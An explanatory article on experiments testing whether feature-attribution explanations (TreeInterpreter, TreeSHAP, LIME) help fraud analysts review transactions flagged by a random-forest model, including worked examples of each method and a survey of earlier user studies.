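# Experiments on whether explanations help professional fraud analysts review flagged transactions

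## The review task and the three explanation methods

Online shops run each card purchase through a statistical model that scores its risk. Software uses the score to approve or decline most purchases, and professional fraud analysts manually review the suspicious ones it cannot decide. These models are usually too large for anyone to read. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have developed methods that give reasons for individual scores, most often as a short list of the inputs that raised or lowered the score. Companies hope these lists will make analysts faster, more accurate, or both.

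Two linked experiments tested whether explanations help professional fraud analysts review flagged transactions. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, gave three analysts real transactions from an online merchant. The analysts saw the transaction alone, the transaction with the model's score, or both with an explanation. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai ran a second experiment with the same merchant and the same three analysts but a changed design. The accuracy results of the two experiments conflict, partly because of details of the task described below.

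### From the checkout to the analyst

Suppose somebody orders headphones from an account opened that morning and asks for delivery to an address that differs from the card's billing address. The merchant is a large online retailer that neither paper names. Its fraud model, a random forest that averages the outputs of many decision trees, gives the order a score between 0 and 1000.

Amarasinghe and colleagues report that software approves orders scoring under 500, which make up 82.1 percent of all transactions, and declines those scoring above 617, another 3.2 percent. Orders between these thresholds, in the review band, go to an analyst. By subtraction, they make up a little under 15 percent of transactions. The merchant also has its own rules that send some orders to review whatever their score. These orders made up 6.2 percent of the dataset, which held 231,362 transactions from late September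 to late November 2019.

Suppose the headphones order scores 560. It opens in a web interface that shows the analyst the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the browser and device type, the location of the buyer's IP address, and the history of the card or account. The interface also shows details such as the billing email and the time since the last transaction. The analyst tries to judge from this information whether the purchase is genuine. A new account and a second address could equally mean a stolen card or a birthday present.

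In ordinary work the analyst then has three options. Approving the order lets it go ahead, and declining it blocks the sale. Escalation passes it to a senior analyst, who digs further and may contact the customer to ask whether the purchase is really theirs. Escalation is much more likely to end in the right decision and takes far more time. (The first experiment left this option out, so its analysts had to approve or decline.)

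Cases in the review band are hard because the thresholds have already removed the orders at both ends of the scale, which the model separates easily. The remaining transactions have similar scores, all within 117 points on a 1000-point scale, so the difference between a 520 and a 590 carries limited information. To beat the model here, an analyst needs something that the score misses, perhaps a delivery address that makes sense given the buyer's surname, or a shopping basket of goods that a thief would have no reason to steal.

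The score is also easy to misread. Jesus and colleagues remark that users may take it as a measure of confidence, with values near the middle of the scale meaning uncertainty. Anyone who read 560 as a 56 percent chance of fraud would greatly overestimate the risk for this merchant, because only about 15 percent of the transactions in the band were fraudulent. The score ranks orders by risk and would have to be converted before anyone could use it as a probability.

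An explanation of a score of 560 describes how the model arrived at an inconclusive number. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this kind of explanation may not suit fraud review at all, because the analysts see only the cases where the model is less confident.

### What errors cost, and how to count them

The two possible mistakes do different kinds of damage. If the headphones order is fraudulent and the analyst approves it, the real cardholder disputes the charge and gets the money back. The merchant loses the headphones and owes the card processor a surcharge. Over time, fraudsters also learn which shops are lax and come back, and processors penalise merchants with high fraud rates.

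If the analyst declines a legitimate order, the merchant may still make the sale, since the customer can try another card. The customer may also give up and perhaps take later purchases to a competitor. This merchant worried more about missed fraud than about blocked customers. The second experiment measured the cost of both errors with Percent Dollar Regret, the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

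Simpler measures count decisions and leave out the money involved. In an invented batch of 100 transactions, 15 are fraudulent. The analyst declines 16 transactions, of which 6 are fraudulent and 10 are legitimate, and approves the other 84.

| Measure | Definition | In the invented batch |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of reviewed transactions that are fraudulent | 15 of 100, or 15% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | Share of fraudulent transactions that the analyst catches | 6 of 15, or 40% |
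| False positive rate | Share of legitimate transactions that the analyst wrongly declines | 10 of 85, or about 12% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | 6 + 75 of 100, or 81% |

The four are tied together. Accuracy is an average of the success rates on fraudulent and on honest orders, and the base rate sets the weights:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{base rate}\times\text{recall} + (1-\text{base rate})\times(1-\text{false positive rate})$$

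An analyst's accuracy will therefore change with the share of fraud in the batch, even if their recall and false positive rate stay fixed. When fraud is rare, a reviewer can also have higher accuracy than the analyst in the table without catching any fraud. Someone who approved all 100 orders without looking would be right 85 times, compared with 81 for that analyst.

Jesus and colleagues chose accuracy, recall and the false positive rate because the make-up of the sample fixes the denominator of each in advance, which let them calculate how many transactions they needed. The denominator of precision, the share of declined orders that are fraudulent, depends on how many orders the analyst declines. Both experiments also timed the decisions.

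### Random forests and additive explanations

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The training software builds one from past transactions whose outcomes are known. It finds the feature and cut-off that best separate fraudulent from legitimate orders, splits the set in two, and repeats this within each part. In a random forest, each tree is built from its own random sample of the training data, and the software considers only a random subset of the features at each split. A new order follows the tests in every tree to an end point, called a leaf, and the forest's output is the average of the trees' outputs.

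Any one path through a tree is easy to follow, but the whole forest is not. The merchant's model could use 111 features, and Saabas (2014) points out in *Interpreting random forests* that a single tree ten levels deep can have thousands of nodes. Even the relevant part of such a model is too large to show an analyst who has a minute to spare.

The experimenters could not swap the forest for something simpler either, because it was running in production and they had no permission to change it. That left post-hoc methods, which leave the model alone and produce an explanation afterwards. The three they picked all yield feature attributions: lists of input features, each with a number for how far it pushed this score up or down. All three share an additive form,

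$$f(x) \approx \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the transaction $x$, $\phi_0$ is a starting value, and $\phi_i$ is the push that the method credits to feature $i$. The methods differ in how they find the $\phi_i$, and for one of them the approximation sign matters.

A very small tree can show how the methods differ. Let $A$ mean that the billing and shipping addresses differ, and $B$ that the account is new. The tree gives a score of 80 if both hold and 0 otherwise. It tests $A$ first, and tests $B$ only where $A$ holds. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates its argument with the same tree, but uses fever and cough instead of addresses and accounts. The four combinations of $A$ and $B$ are equally common in the training data, so the average score is 20. The headphones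 order meets both conditions and scores 80, which is 60 points above the average. How many of those 60 points should be attributed to the differing addresses, and how many to the new account?

### TreeInterpreter

TreeInterpreter is a small, free program by Ando Saabas, a software developer. His blog post introducing the method opens with a fraud analyst who wants to know why a model flagged a card transaction. Every node in a decision tree, not just every leaf, has a value, which is the average outcome of the training cases that passed through it. At the root, this is the average over the tree's whole training sample. As an order moves down the tree, the value changes at each step, and TreeInterpreter attributes each change to the feature the tree tested at that step.

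For one tree the result is an exact decomposition,

$$f(x) = c_{\text{root}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{contrib}(x,k), \qquad \text{contrib}(x,k) = \sum_{\text{splits on } k} \left(v_{\text{child}} - v_{\text{parent}}\right)$$

where $c_{\text{root}}$ is the value at the root, $K$ is the number of features, and the second sum runs over those steps of the order's path at which the tree tested feature $k$. For a forest, the program averages the root values and the contributions over all the trees. The documentation of *treeinterpreter* puts the result in one line: a prediction equals a bias term plus one contribution for each feature.

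In the small tree, the value at the root is 20. The addresses differ, so the headphones order moves to a node where half the training cases score 80 and half score 0. The value there is 40, so the addresses contribute +20. The account is new, so the order then moves to the leaf with the value 80, and the account contributes +40.

Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues published essentially the same procedure a year before the blog post, in *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013). They extended earlier work on forests that predict numbers to forests that sort cases into classes. Their example uses ten iris flowers of two species and a forest of two trees. For one flower, the starting probability of being a *virginica* is 0.5. Petal length, which the flower's paths test three times across the two trees, contributes −0.625 and sepal width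 contributes +0.125, giving a probability of zero. Features that neither tree uses contribute nothing.

The method takes little computation because it needs only one pass down each tree, and the contributions add up to the output. (In forests whose trees vote for a class, Palczewska and colleagues show that the sum is exact if each leaf contains cases of only one class.) The output can be puzzling, though, because the same fact can have different contributions in different cases. A commenter on the blog post tried the program on house prices and found that the number of rooms took 96 off one prediction and 44 off another, although the two homes differed only in floor area. Saabas replied that a change in a feature near the top of a tree can send a case down a different branch, where the later tests are different too. Similarly, an analyst reviewing dozens of orders may find that "account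 is new" weighs heavily in one and hardly at all in the next.

The other property, that credit depends on the sequence in which the tree runs its tests, is more of a defect. Testing $B$ before $A$ would give a tree with the same scores, but TreeInterpreter would then report +20 for the account and +40 for the addresses. If an order has different addresses but an old account, the score is 0. With $A$ tested first, TreeInterpreter gives +20 for the addresses and −40 for the account. With $B$ tested first, the path ends after one step, so the account gets −20 and the addresses do not appear in the explanation. An analyst would therefore see a warning about the addresses with one tree and nothing about them with the other, even though the two trees give every order the same score.

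### TreeSHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) removes the dependence on order by averaging over all orders of the features. It is based on a method from cooperative game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, for dividing a team's winnings among players who contribute jointly. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output.

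The calculation needs a value for every possible partial team, meaning every set $S$ of features that one might reveal while keeping the others hidden. Lundberg and colleagues define it as the expected output given only the revealed features, $f_x(S) = E[f(x) \mid x_S]$. The attribution for feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

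where $N$ is the set of all $M$ features. The bracket is the change in the expected output when one reveals feature $i$ on top of the set $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the formula amounts to a simple recipe: reveal the features one at a time, note how far each one moves the expected output, repeat for every order of revealing, and take the average.

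With two features there are two orders. Revealing the addresses first moves the expected score from 20 to 40, and the account then moves it from 40 to 80. Revealing the account first moves it from 20 to 40, and the addresses supply the last 40. Each feature thus gets 20 in one order and 40 in the other:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(40-20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-40) = 30, \qquad \phi_B = 30$$

An even split seems right when two conditions are both necessary and play the same role. Lundberg and colleagues tested this intuition by showing the fever-and-cough version of the tree to 34 people from an online labour market and letting them divide the 60 points however they chose. The equal split was the most common answer. Fewer people gave more to the feature that the tree tests first, and fewer still gave more to the one it tests second, as TreeInterpreter does.

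The stronger argument for SHAP is that it is consistent, meaning that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. The small tree shows that TreeInterpreter is not consistent. Suppose the merchant changes the model so that a new account always adds 10 points, whatever the addresses. An order with both features now scores 90, and the average is 25. Since the account is now the more important feature, a newly trained tree tests it first. TreeInterpreter then credits the addresses with 40 points and the account with only 25, down from 40, even though the account's effect has grown. SHAP gives the account 35 and the addresses 30. Lundberg and colleagues cite a proof that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that are consistent, add up to the model's output, and give nothing to a missing feature.

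It is less clear how much this matters in a real forest. Because candidate features are chosen at random, some trees will test the addresses before the account and others will test the account first. If the trees were split evenly between the two orders, TreeInterpreter's average for the original example would be 30 for each, the same as SHAP's. With 111 features, the orders may not balance this way, and in the first experiment the two methods agreed on only about half of the features they listed.

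For a long time, the obstacle to using Shapley values was the amount of computation. With 111 features there are $2^{111}$ possible sets $S$, a number with 34 digits. TreeSHAP, the version for tree models that both experiments used, avoids this by using the structure of the trees. To find the expected output for one set $S$, one can walk down the tree, following the order's own branch where the tree tests a revealed feature and both branches where it tests a hidden one, with each of the two weighted by the share of training cases that went that way. TreeSHAP does this for all the sets at once by tracking what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each leaf. The work grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, whereas the work of the direct calculation doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and colleagues report that a model of 1,000 trees,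 ten levels deep, with 100 features, took 0.08 seconds to explain.

Versions of SHAP that treat the model as a black box estimate its expected output from a chosen reference set of cases. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) used a public dataset of card payments to compare explanations based on only normal reference transactions with explanations based on only fraudulent ones. The listed features changed, and random forests were among the more sensitive models. Larger reference sets also took longer to process, with one explanation of a random forest taking about 23 seconds for 600 reference transactions and nearly four minutes for 4,000. TreeSHAP in the form described above needs no separate reference set because it uses the counts of training cases stored in the trees. Its starting value still depends on the training data, so "pushed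 the score up" always means up from the average for a particular population.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations and comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It makes no use of the inside of the model, so it works as well for a neural network as for a forest. It feeds the model many altered versions of the case, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula to them that is supposed to hold in the neighbourhood of the original. In general terms LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

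$$\underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}} \;\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered case, $z'$ is its simplified description, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that is larger for cases closer to the original $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for the complexity of $g$. In practice $g$ is a linear formula, and its coefficients are the attributions.

For tables of data such as transactions, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked through what the standard software does. It goes like this, for numerical features:

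1. Divide the range of each feature into four bins with a quarter of the training data in each.
2. Create artificial cases, 5,000 by default. For each feature separately, pick one of the four bins at random and draw a value from within it.
3. Describe each artificial case by a row of ones and zeros: one if the feature falls in the same bin as in the original case, zero if it does not.
4. Run the model on every artificial case and note its output.
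5. Weight each artificial case by $\exp\left(-m/2\nu^2\right)$, where $m$ is the number of features that fall in a different bin from the original and $\nu$, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls off.
6. Fit a linear regression of the outputs on the ones and zeros, with a mild penalty on large coefficients.

Bins help the reader because an explanation can give a range ("account age under two days"), while the other methods only name the feature. Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that if the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

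LIME's explanations may be less "local" than the word suggests, however. The default bandwidth is $\nu = \sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features. An artificial case lands in a different bin from the original order for about three-quarters of its features, so $m$ is close to $0.75d$ and the weight is close to $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, however many features there are. For 111 numerical features, about 95 percent of the artificial cases would have weights within 6 percent of 0.61. Nearly all of them therefore count about equally, and hardly any resemble the original order. This arithmetic is only indicative, because the merchant's data surely included categories as well as numbers, and LIME samples categories somewhat differently, but it suggests that a small example can leave out the weights with little loss.

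Garreau and von Luxburg show that with equal weights and many samples the coefficient of feature $j$ settles at

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\,\bigl(E[f(x) \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in its original bin}] - E[f(x)]\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the number of bins. In the small tree each feature has two possible values, so $p = 2$. The average score is 20, and it is 40 among orders whose addresses differ, which gives a coefficient of $2 \times (40-20) = 40$. The account gets 40 by the same calculation. The best-fitting intercept is −20. For the headphones order, then, the formula predicts $-20 + 40 + 40 = 60$, and the tree's actual score is 80.

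| | TreeInterpreter | TreeSHAP | LIME, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Addresses differ | +20 | +30 | +40 |
| Account is new | +40 | +30 | +40 |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 60 |

No straight-line formula can do better here. The tree's score jumps only when an order has both features, and a sum of two separate effects cannot reproduce that. The fit is therefore 20 points too low for orders with both features or neither, and 20 points too high for orders with only one. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is strongly non-linear even near the case in question, and they suggested measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. Random forests consist of trees with abrupt steps, and Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models of this kind. Psychoula and colleagues,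 working with card payments, saw large gaps between the model's prediction and LIME's approximation when many of the features were categorical.

LIME draws each feature of its artificial cases separately, so the connections between features are lost. It can easily create an order from an account that was opened yesterday but has three years of purchases. The forest still scores that order, and the score affects the explanation, even though nothing in the training data resembled the order. Because the cases are random, two runs on the same order can also give different coefficients and even a different ranking. Using more artificial cases reduces this variation.

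Jesus and colleagues handled LIME's randomness by fixing the random seed, which makes a run repeatable, and by setting the number of artificial cases to 5,000. This number was the only setting that improved LIME's own measure of fit in their preliminary tests. They gave LIME 100,000 transactions from the model's training set to compute the distribution of each feature. They ran SHAP and TreeInterpreter with their standard settings.

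### What appeared on the analyst's screen

The analysts in both experiments did not see these formulas. The researchers presented the explanations from all three methods in the same format because they wanted to compare the content. Analysts who recognised a method by its layout might have come to favour or distrust it for that reason alone.

For each transaction, the software ranked the features by the absolute size of their attributions and kept the top six. It replaced each feature's internal name with a plain-language description and converted the values into familiar units, such as days where the model used seconds. Features that lowered the fraud score appeared in green, and those that raised it appeared in red. For the headphones, the list might include a red line about an account less than a day old, another about the two addresses, and a green one about a card with a long, uneventful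 history. The second experiment kept this format and placed the list underneath the transaction details.

Analysts saw only six of the 111 features and did not see the starting value, so they could not check whether the attributions added up to the score. TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP guarantee that they do, but LIME does not. The display would also have hidden much of the disagreement in the small example, because all three methods would have produced the same two red lines, differing at most in their order.

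## What tests on students and online workers had shown by 2021

Around 2020, many researchers expected explanations to help people catch a model's mistakes. An analyst who sees only a score of 560 can accept it or ignore it, but if the analyst also sees that the score is based mainly on the account being a day old, they can ask whether that is a good reason. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) described how explanations might help. Reviewers might question a prediction if the model's reasons seem odd, notice something they had overlooked, or finish the case sooner if the reasons look sensible.

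Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, described another way explanations might help people decide when to trust a prediction. When a model is unsure, its explanation may have no single feature that stands out, and the lack of a clear reason could make the reader more cautious. Methods such as LIME and SHAP were developed in large part to help people judge when to trust a prediction. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, nobody had tested whether the methods did this for people making decisions with a model's help.

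### Three kinds of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticised the field for relying on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They divided evaluations of explanations into three kinds, shown here with examples from fraud review.

| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Researchers compute a formal measure of quality | Measuring how closely LIME's formula fits the forest |
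| Human-grounded | Usually lay participants | People do a simplified task | Online workers guess the model's score from an explanation |
| Application-grounded | The intended users | Users do their real task, or part of it | Fraud analysts decide on real transactions |

Some measures of explanation quality are easy to compute, but researchers still have to show that they track something people need. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommended them mainly for types of explanation that had already passed tests with people. Human-grounded tests allow large samples without the cost of hiring experts. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change would alter that output. The 34 online workers who divided up the points in the fever-and-cough example took part in such a test.

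Application-grounded tests are slow and expensive, but only they directly measure whether an explanation helps people with the task it was designed for. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which features of a real task a simplified version must keep for its results to carry over. This question mattered because most of the evidence available by 2021 came from lay participants, meaning students or paid online workers with no professional experience of the task.

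### SHAP for checking alerts

The study by Weerts and colleagues had the purpose closest to fraud review. One of the researchers, van Ipenburg, worked at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, and the team wanted to know whether SHAP helps people process alerts, which are cases that a model has flagged, for example as possible fraud. The 159 participants, mostly students, stood in for bank staff and checked predictions about incomes and school grades in place of real alerts.

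In every case, a random forest had made a positive prediction, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. Participants always saw the features of the case and the model's confidence score, which is its estimated probability that the prediction was correct. In half of the tasks they also saw SHAP values, so the study measured what an explanation adds when people already have a score.

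In the income experiment, 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course used five features from US census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw each of ten cases twice, first without SHAP and then with it. Their answers were correct 59 percent of the time without SHAP and 61 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

A study may find no difference because it was too small to detect one. Weerts and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction. The test somewhat overstated the certainty of this result, because it treated 978 pairs of answers as independent although they came from 102 people judging the same ten cases. The design may also have hidden some of the benefit of explanations, because people may not like to change an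 answer they have just given.

Self-reported mental effort hardly differed either, averaging 4.74 on a nine-point scale without SHAP and 4.81 with it. This comparison is less reliable, because the cases with SHAP were different from those without, and the researchers left out two SHAP cases that participants had found unusually easy.

Afterwards the students discussed the ten cases in small groups and wrote 22 reports on how one could have told the correct predictions from the wrong ones. They mentioned the features of the case most often, followed by the confidence score. They counted SHAP values in favour of the prediction when the values seemed sensible, and mentally adjusted the score when they seemed odd. One group thought a probability was too low because the model had counted a capital gain as evidence against a high income. Researchers had hoped people would use explanations this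 way, but doing so did not make the students noticeably more accurate.

For the school-grades experiment, Weerts and colleagues recruited 57 people, mainly graduate and doctoral students who knew the basics of SHAP. Each case was a pupil at one of two Portuguese schools, described by 13 features, and the forest predicted the pupil's results in mathematics. This time the researchers used a crossover design, in which one group saw set A with SHAP and set B without, and the other group saw the reverse. Every case therefore appeared in both conditions, and nobody judged the same case twice.

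SHAP again had no significant effect on accuracy or effort. Whether the SHAP values agreed with common sense, which the team had measured beforehand by asking 20 students how much each feature ought to count, also made no significant difference. These results are much less conclusive than those on income. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on accuracy ran from roughly half to 2.6 times the odds of a correct answer, so SHAP could still have been useful or seriously harmful. The team drew no conclusion about speed because the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical model.

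The explanations did change what people paid attention to. Participants gave a reason for each answer, and in one case 2 of the 20 people who answered without SHAP mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who had it. In another case, 1 of 17 people mentioned higher education without SHAP, compared with 8 of 27 with it. Weerts and colleagues found such shifts in five of the fourteen cases, mostly for features with large SHAP values.

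Paying more attention to a feature does not necessarily lead to a better decision. In a false alert, the features that raised the score most are the ones that caused the error, and an explanation lists them first. A reviewer needs other knowledge to see that they are misleading in this case.

### Knowing when to rely on the model

Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow a model's output. It is appropriate when people follow the model where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues at IBM used the same census data to test whether showing a confidence score or a SHAP explanation makes reliance more appropriate.

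Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After 20 practice cases, each participant predicted the incomes of 40 people from eight features. For each case, participants made their own prediction, saw some information from the model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of model confidence, so difficult cases were more common than usual. The model was right in 75 percent of the cases, and participants were right in 65 percent before any help.

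Without a confidence score, people switched to the model's answer about equally often whether its prediction was nearly certain or close to a guess. With the score, they switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80 percent. Their reliance became more appropriate, but their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the same cases were hard for the model and for the people. Most people already agreed with the model when its confidence was high, and their own guesses were no better than its answers when its confidence was low. The same problem could arise in fraud review, where analysts mainly see transactions that are hard for the model to classify.

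Zhang and colleagues showed nine more participants a bar chart of SHAP values with each prediction, but no confidence score. They compared this group with two groups of nine from the main experiment, one that had seen only the prediction and one that had also seen its confidence score. The SHAP group switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every confidence level, much like the prediction-only group. Final accuracy was slightly lower with SHAP, but it did not differ significantly between the three groups.

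Groups of nine are far too small to show that SHAP has no effect on accuracy. The result on reliance is more informative, because the confidence score had a clear effect in a group of the same size. The SHAP chart contained much of the same information as the score. SHAP values add up to the model's output, so a careful reader could have estimated the model's certainty from the bars. Participants apparently did not make this estimate, or did not act on it.

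### Trust, preference and performance

Many evaluations at the time asked people whether they trusted or liked an explanation, or whether they could use it to predict the model's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such evaluations correctly predict how explanations affect actual decisions.

In one decision task, 102 online workers judged whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals. The researchers simulated an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Eighteen people worked without it and were right in 46 percent of cases. Nineteen saw its recommendations and were right in 68 percent. The other 65 saw both recommendations and explanations and were right in 74 percent, significantly better than with recommendations alone (p = 0.02).

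So explanations can help lay participants, but this figure warrants caution. The statistical test treated 2,016 answers as independent, and the group without explanations had only 19 people, so a few weak performers could account for part of the gap. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75 percent, slightly more than the group with explanations.

The explanations were also very different from feature attributions. Some showed four photographs of meals that the system treated as similar, and others listed the ingredients it had recognised. Both could expose a mistake directly. In one case the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who noticed knew that its recommendation was worthless. A SHAP list for a card transaction seldom offers such an obvious clue, because an entry such as "account less than a day old" is true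 whether the order is fraudulent or not.

Sixty-three percent of participants preferred the lists of ingredients to the photographs, and 65 percent trusted the system more when it gave them lists. But when the system was wrong, participants answered correctly 48 percent of the time with the lists, compared with 63 percent with the photographs.

A separate group of 183 workers had to predict what the system would decide instead of judging the meals themselves. They were 64 percent accurate with both types of explanation, and most preferred the photographs. This simplified task gave the opposite result on preference and did not show the difference in performance. Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because predicting the system takes more effort. People have to study an explanation to do it, whereas people judging a meal can glance at the recommendation and move on.

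### When the model is better than its users

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that people in earlier experiments who worked with a model and its explanations often did better than people working alone, but worse than the model would have done by itself. Their examples include the two studies above and an experiment in which online workers tried to spot fake hotel reviews.

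| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with model and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Income, Zhang and colleagues | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Fat content, Buçinca and colleagues | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In such a setting, an explanation can raise accuracy just by being persuasive. Take a task with two possible answers and a model that is right in a share $a$ of cases. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept the model's answer in an extra share $\delta$ of cases where they would otherwise have overruled it, and that it does so equally often whether the model is right or wrong. Their accuracy then changes by

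$$a\delta - (1-a)\delta = (2a-1)\,\delta$$

If people accept ten more of a model's answers per hundred cases without getting better at spotting its mistakes, their accuracy rises by 7.4 percentage points when the model is right 87 percent of the time, but does not change when it is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues had seen signs of this in the hotel-review experiment, where explanations made people more willing to accept the model's answers, whether or not they were correct.

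Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their study, presented at a conference in 2021, was much larger than the others, with 1,626 online workers and about 100 per condition. Some workers judged whether 50 reviews, of either beer or books, were positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in American law school admissions. The model was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Workers could earn a bonus for high accuracy, but not by simply copying the model.

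Some participants worked alone, and others saw the model's recommendation with its confidence. The rest saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as important. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, because no automatic method gave reasonable ones.

On all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions), people who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were more accurate than either the model or people working alone. On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 percent accurate, the model was 84 percent accurate, and the two together were 89 percent accurate. Adding highlights for the predicted answer gave 88 percent, not a significant difference. On the book reviews and logic questions, explanations also brought no significant gain over showing only the recommendation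 and confidence.

The average results combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Since the model was right on 84 percent of the reviews, a gain of one point on those cases offsets a loss of about five points on the rest. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that these obvious errors made participants more sceptical.

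They also tried to design better explanations. One version showed evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. It made people less inclined to follow the model in those cases but did not significantly improve accuracy. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by a researcher did not help significantly either, so LIME's flaws were probably not the whole problem. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of people who saw these hand-picked explanations called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. As with the photographs of meals, how useful people found an explanation was a poor guide to how well they decided.

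### Closer to fraud analysts

At least one user study from this period dealt with card fraud. Ji's *Explainable AI methods for credit card fraud detection* (2021) compared LIME with SHAP. In *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*, Mendes de Lima and Pisani (2026) report that Ji's users trusted the system more when it gave explanations, and that LIME did slightly better than SHAP. They do not say whether the users had experience of fraud work. Even if the users did, the results of Buçinca and colleagues are a reason not to treat higher trust as a sign of better decisions.

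A separate 2018 study by Lundberg and other colleagues tested whether a model could help professionals, in this case anaesthesiologists, predict low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors' predictions improved, but the study had no condition in which they saw the model's risk score without an explanation, so the improvement could have come from the score alone.

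## The first experiment with fraud analysts, published in 2021

Jesus and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the score. They presented it in March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. As far as they knew, nobody had measured how different explanation methods affect people's decisions using a real task, real data and real users.

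Jesus and colleagues wanted to measure analysts' decisions directly. They accept that a good explanation should match the model closely and that similar cases should get similar explanations, but an explanation with both properties can still slow an analyst down or lead to a worse decision.

### XAI Test

They call their procedure XAI Test, after the common abbreviation for explainable AI. It has five steps:

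1. State the hypotheses.
2. Settle the set-up, including the users, the data, the model, the explanation methods and the measures of performance.
3. Choose the statistical tests.
4. Run the experiment in three stages.
5. Apply the tests to the results.

Most of this is ordinary experimental practice. The important step is the fourth, in which each stage adds one kind of information. The data-only condition comes first and shows the transaction alone, the score condition then adds the score, and the explanation condition finally adds an explanation.

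Comparing the score condition with the data-only condition measures the effect of the score. Comparing the explanation condition with the score condition measures the effect of adding an explanation to the score. A company deciding whether to show its analysts anything from the model can compare the explanation condition with the data-only condition.

The middle condition can change the advice a company would draw from the results. In this experiment, analysts were right 62.0 percent of the time with data only and 59.7 percent of the time with a score and a SHAP explanation. Without the middle condition, SHAP would seem to make decisions slightly worse. But accuracy with the score alone was 51.0 percent, so the difference of 2.3 points breaks down as

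$$\underbrace{59.7 - 62.0}_{\text{score and SHAP}} = \underbrace{(51.0 - 62.0)}_{\text{score}} + \underbrace{(59.7 - 51.0)}_{\text{SHAP}} = -11.0 + 8.7$$

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the score did the damage and the explanation repaired most of it.

Jesus and colleagues ran the stages one after another, starting with data only, so that the analysts could get used to each kind of information before seeing the next. A drawback is that the analysts had more practice by the time they saw explanations.

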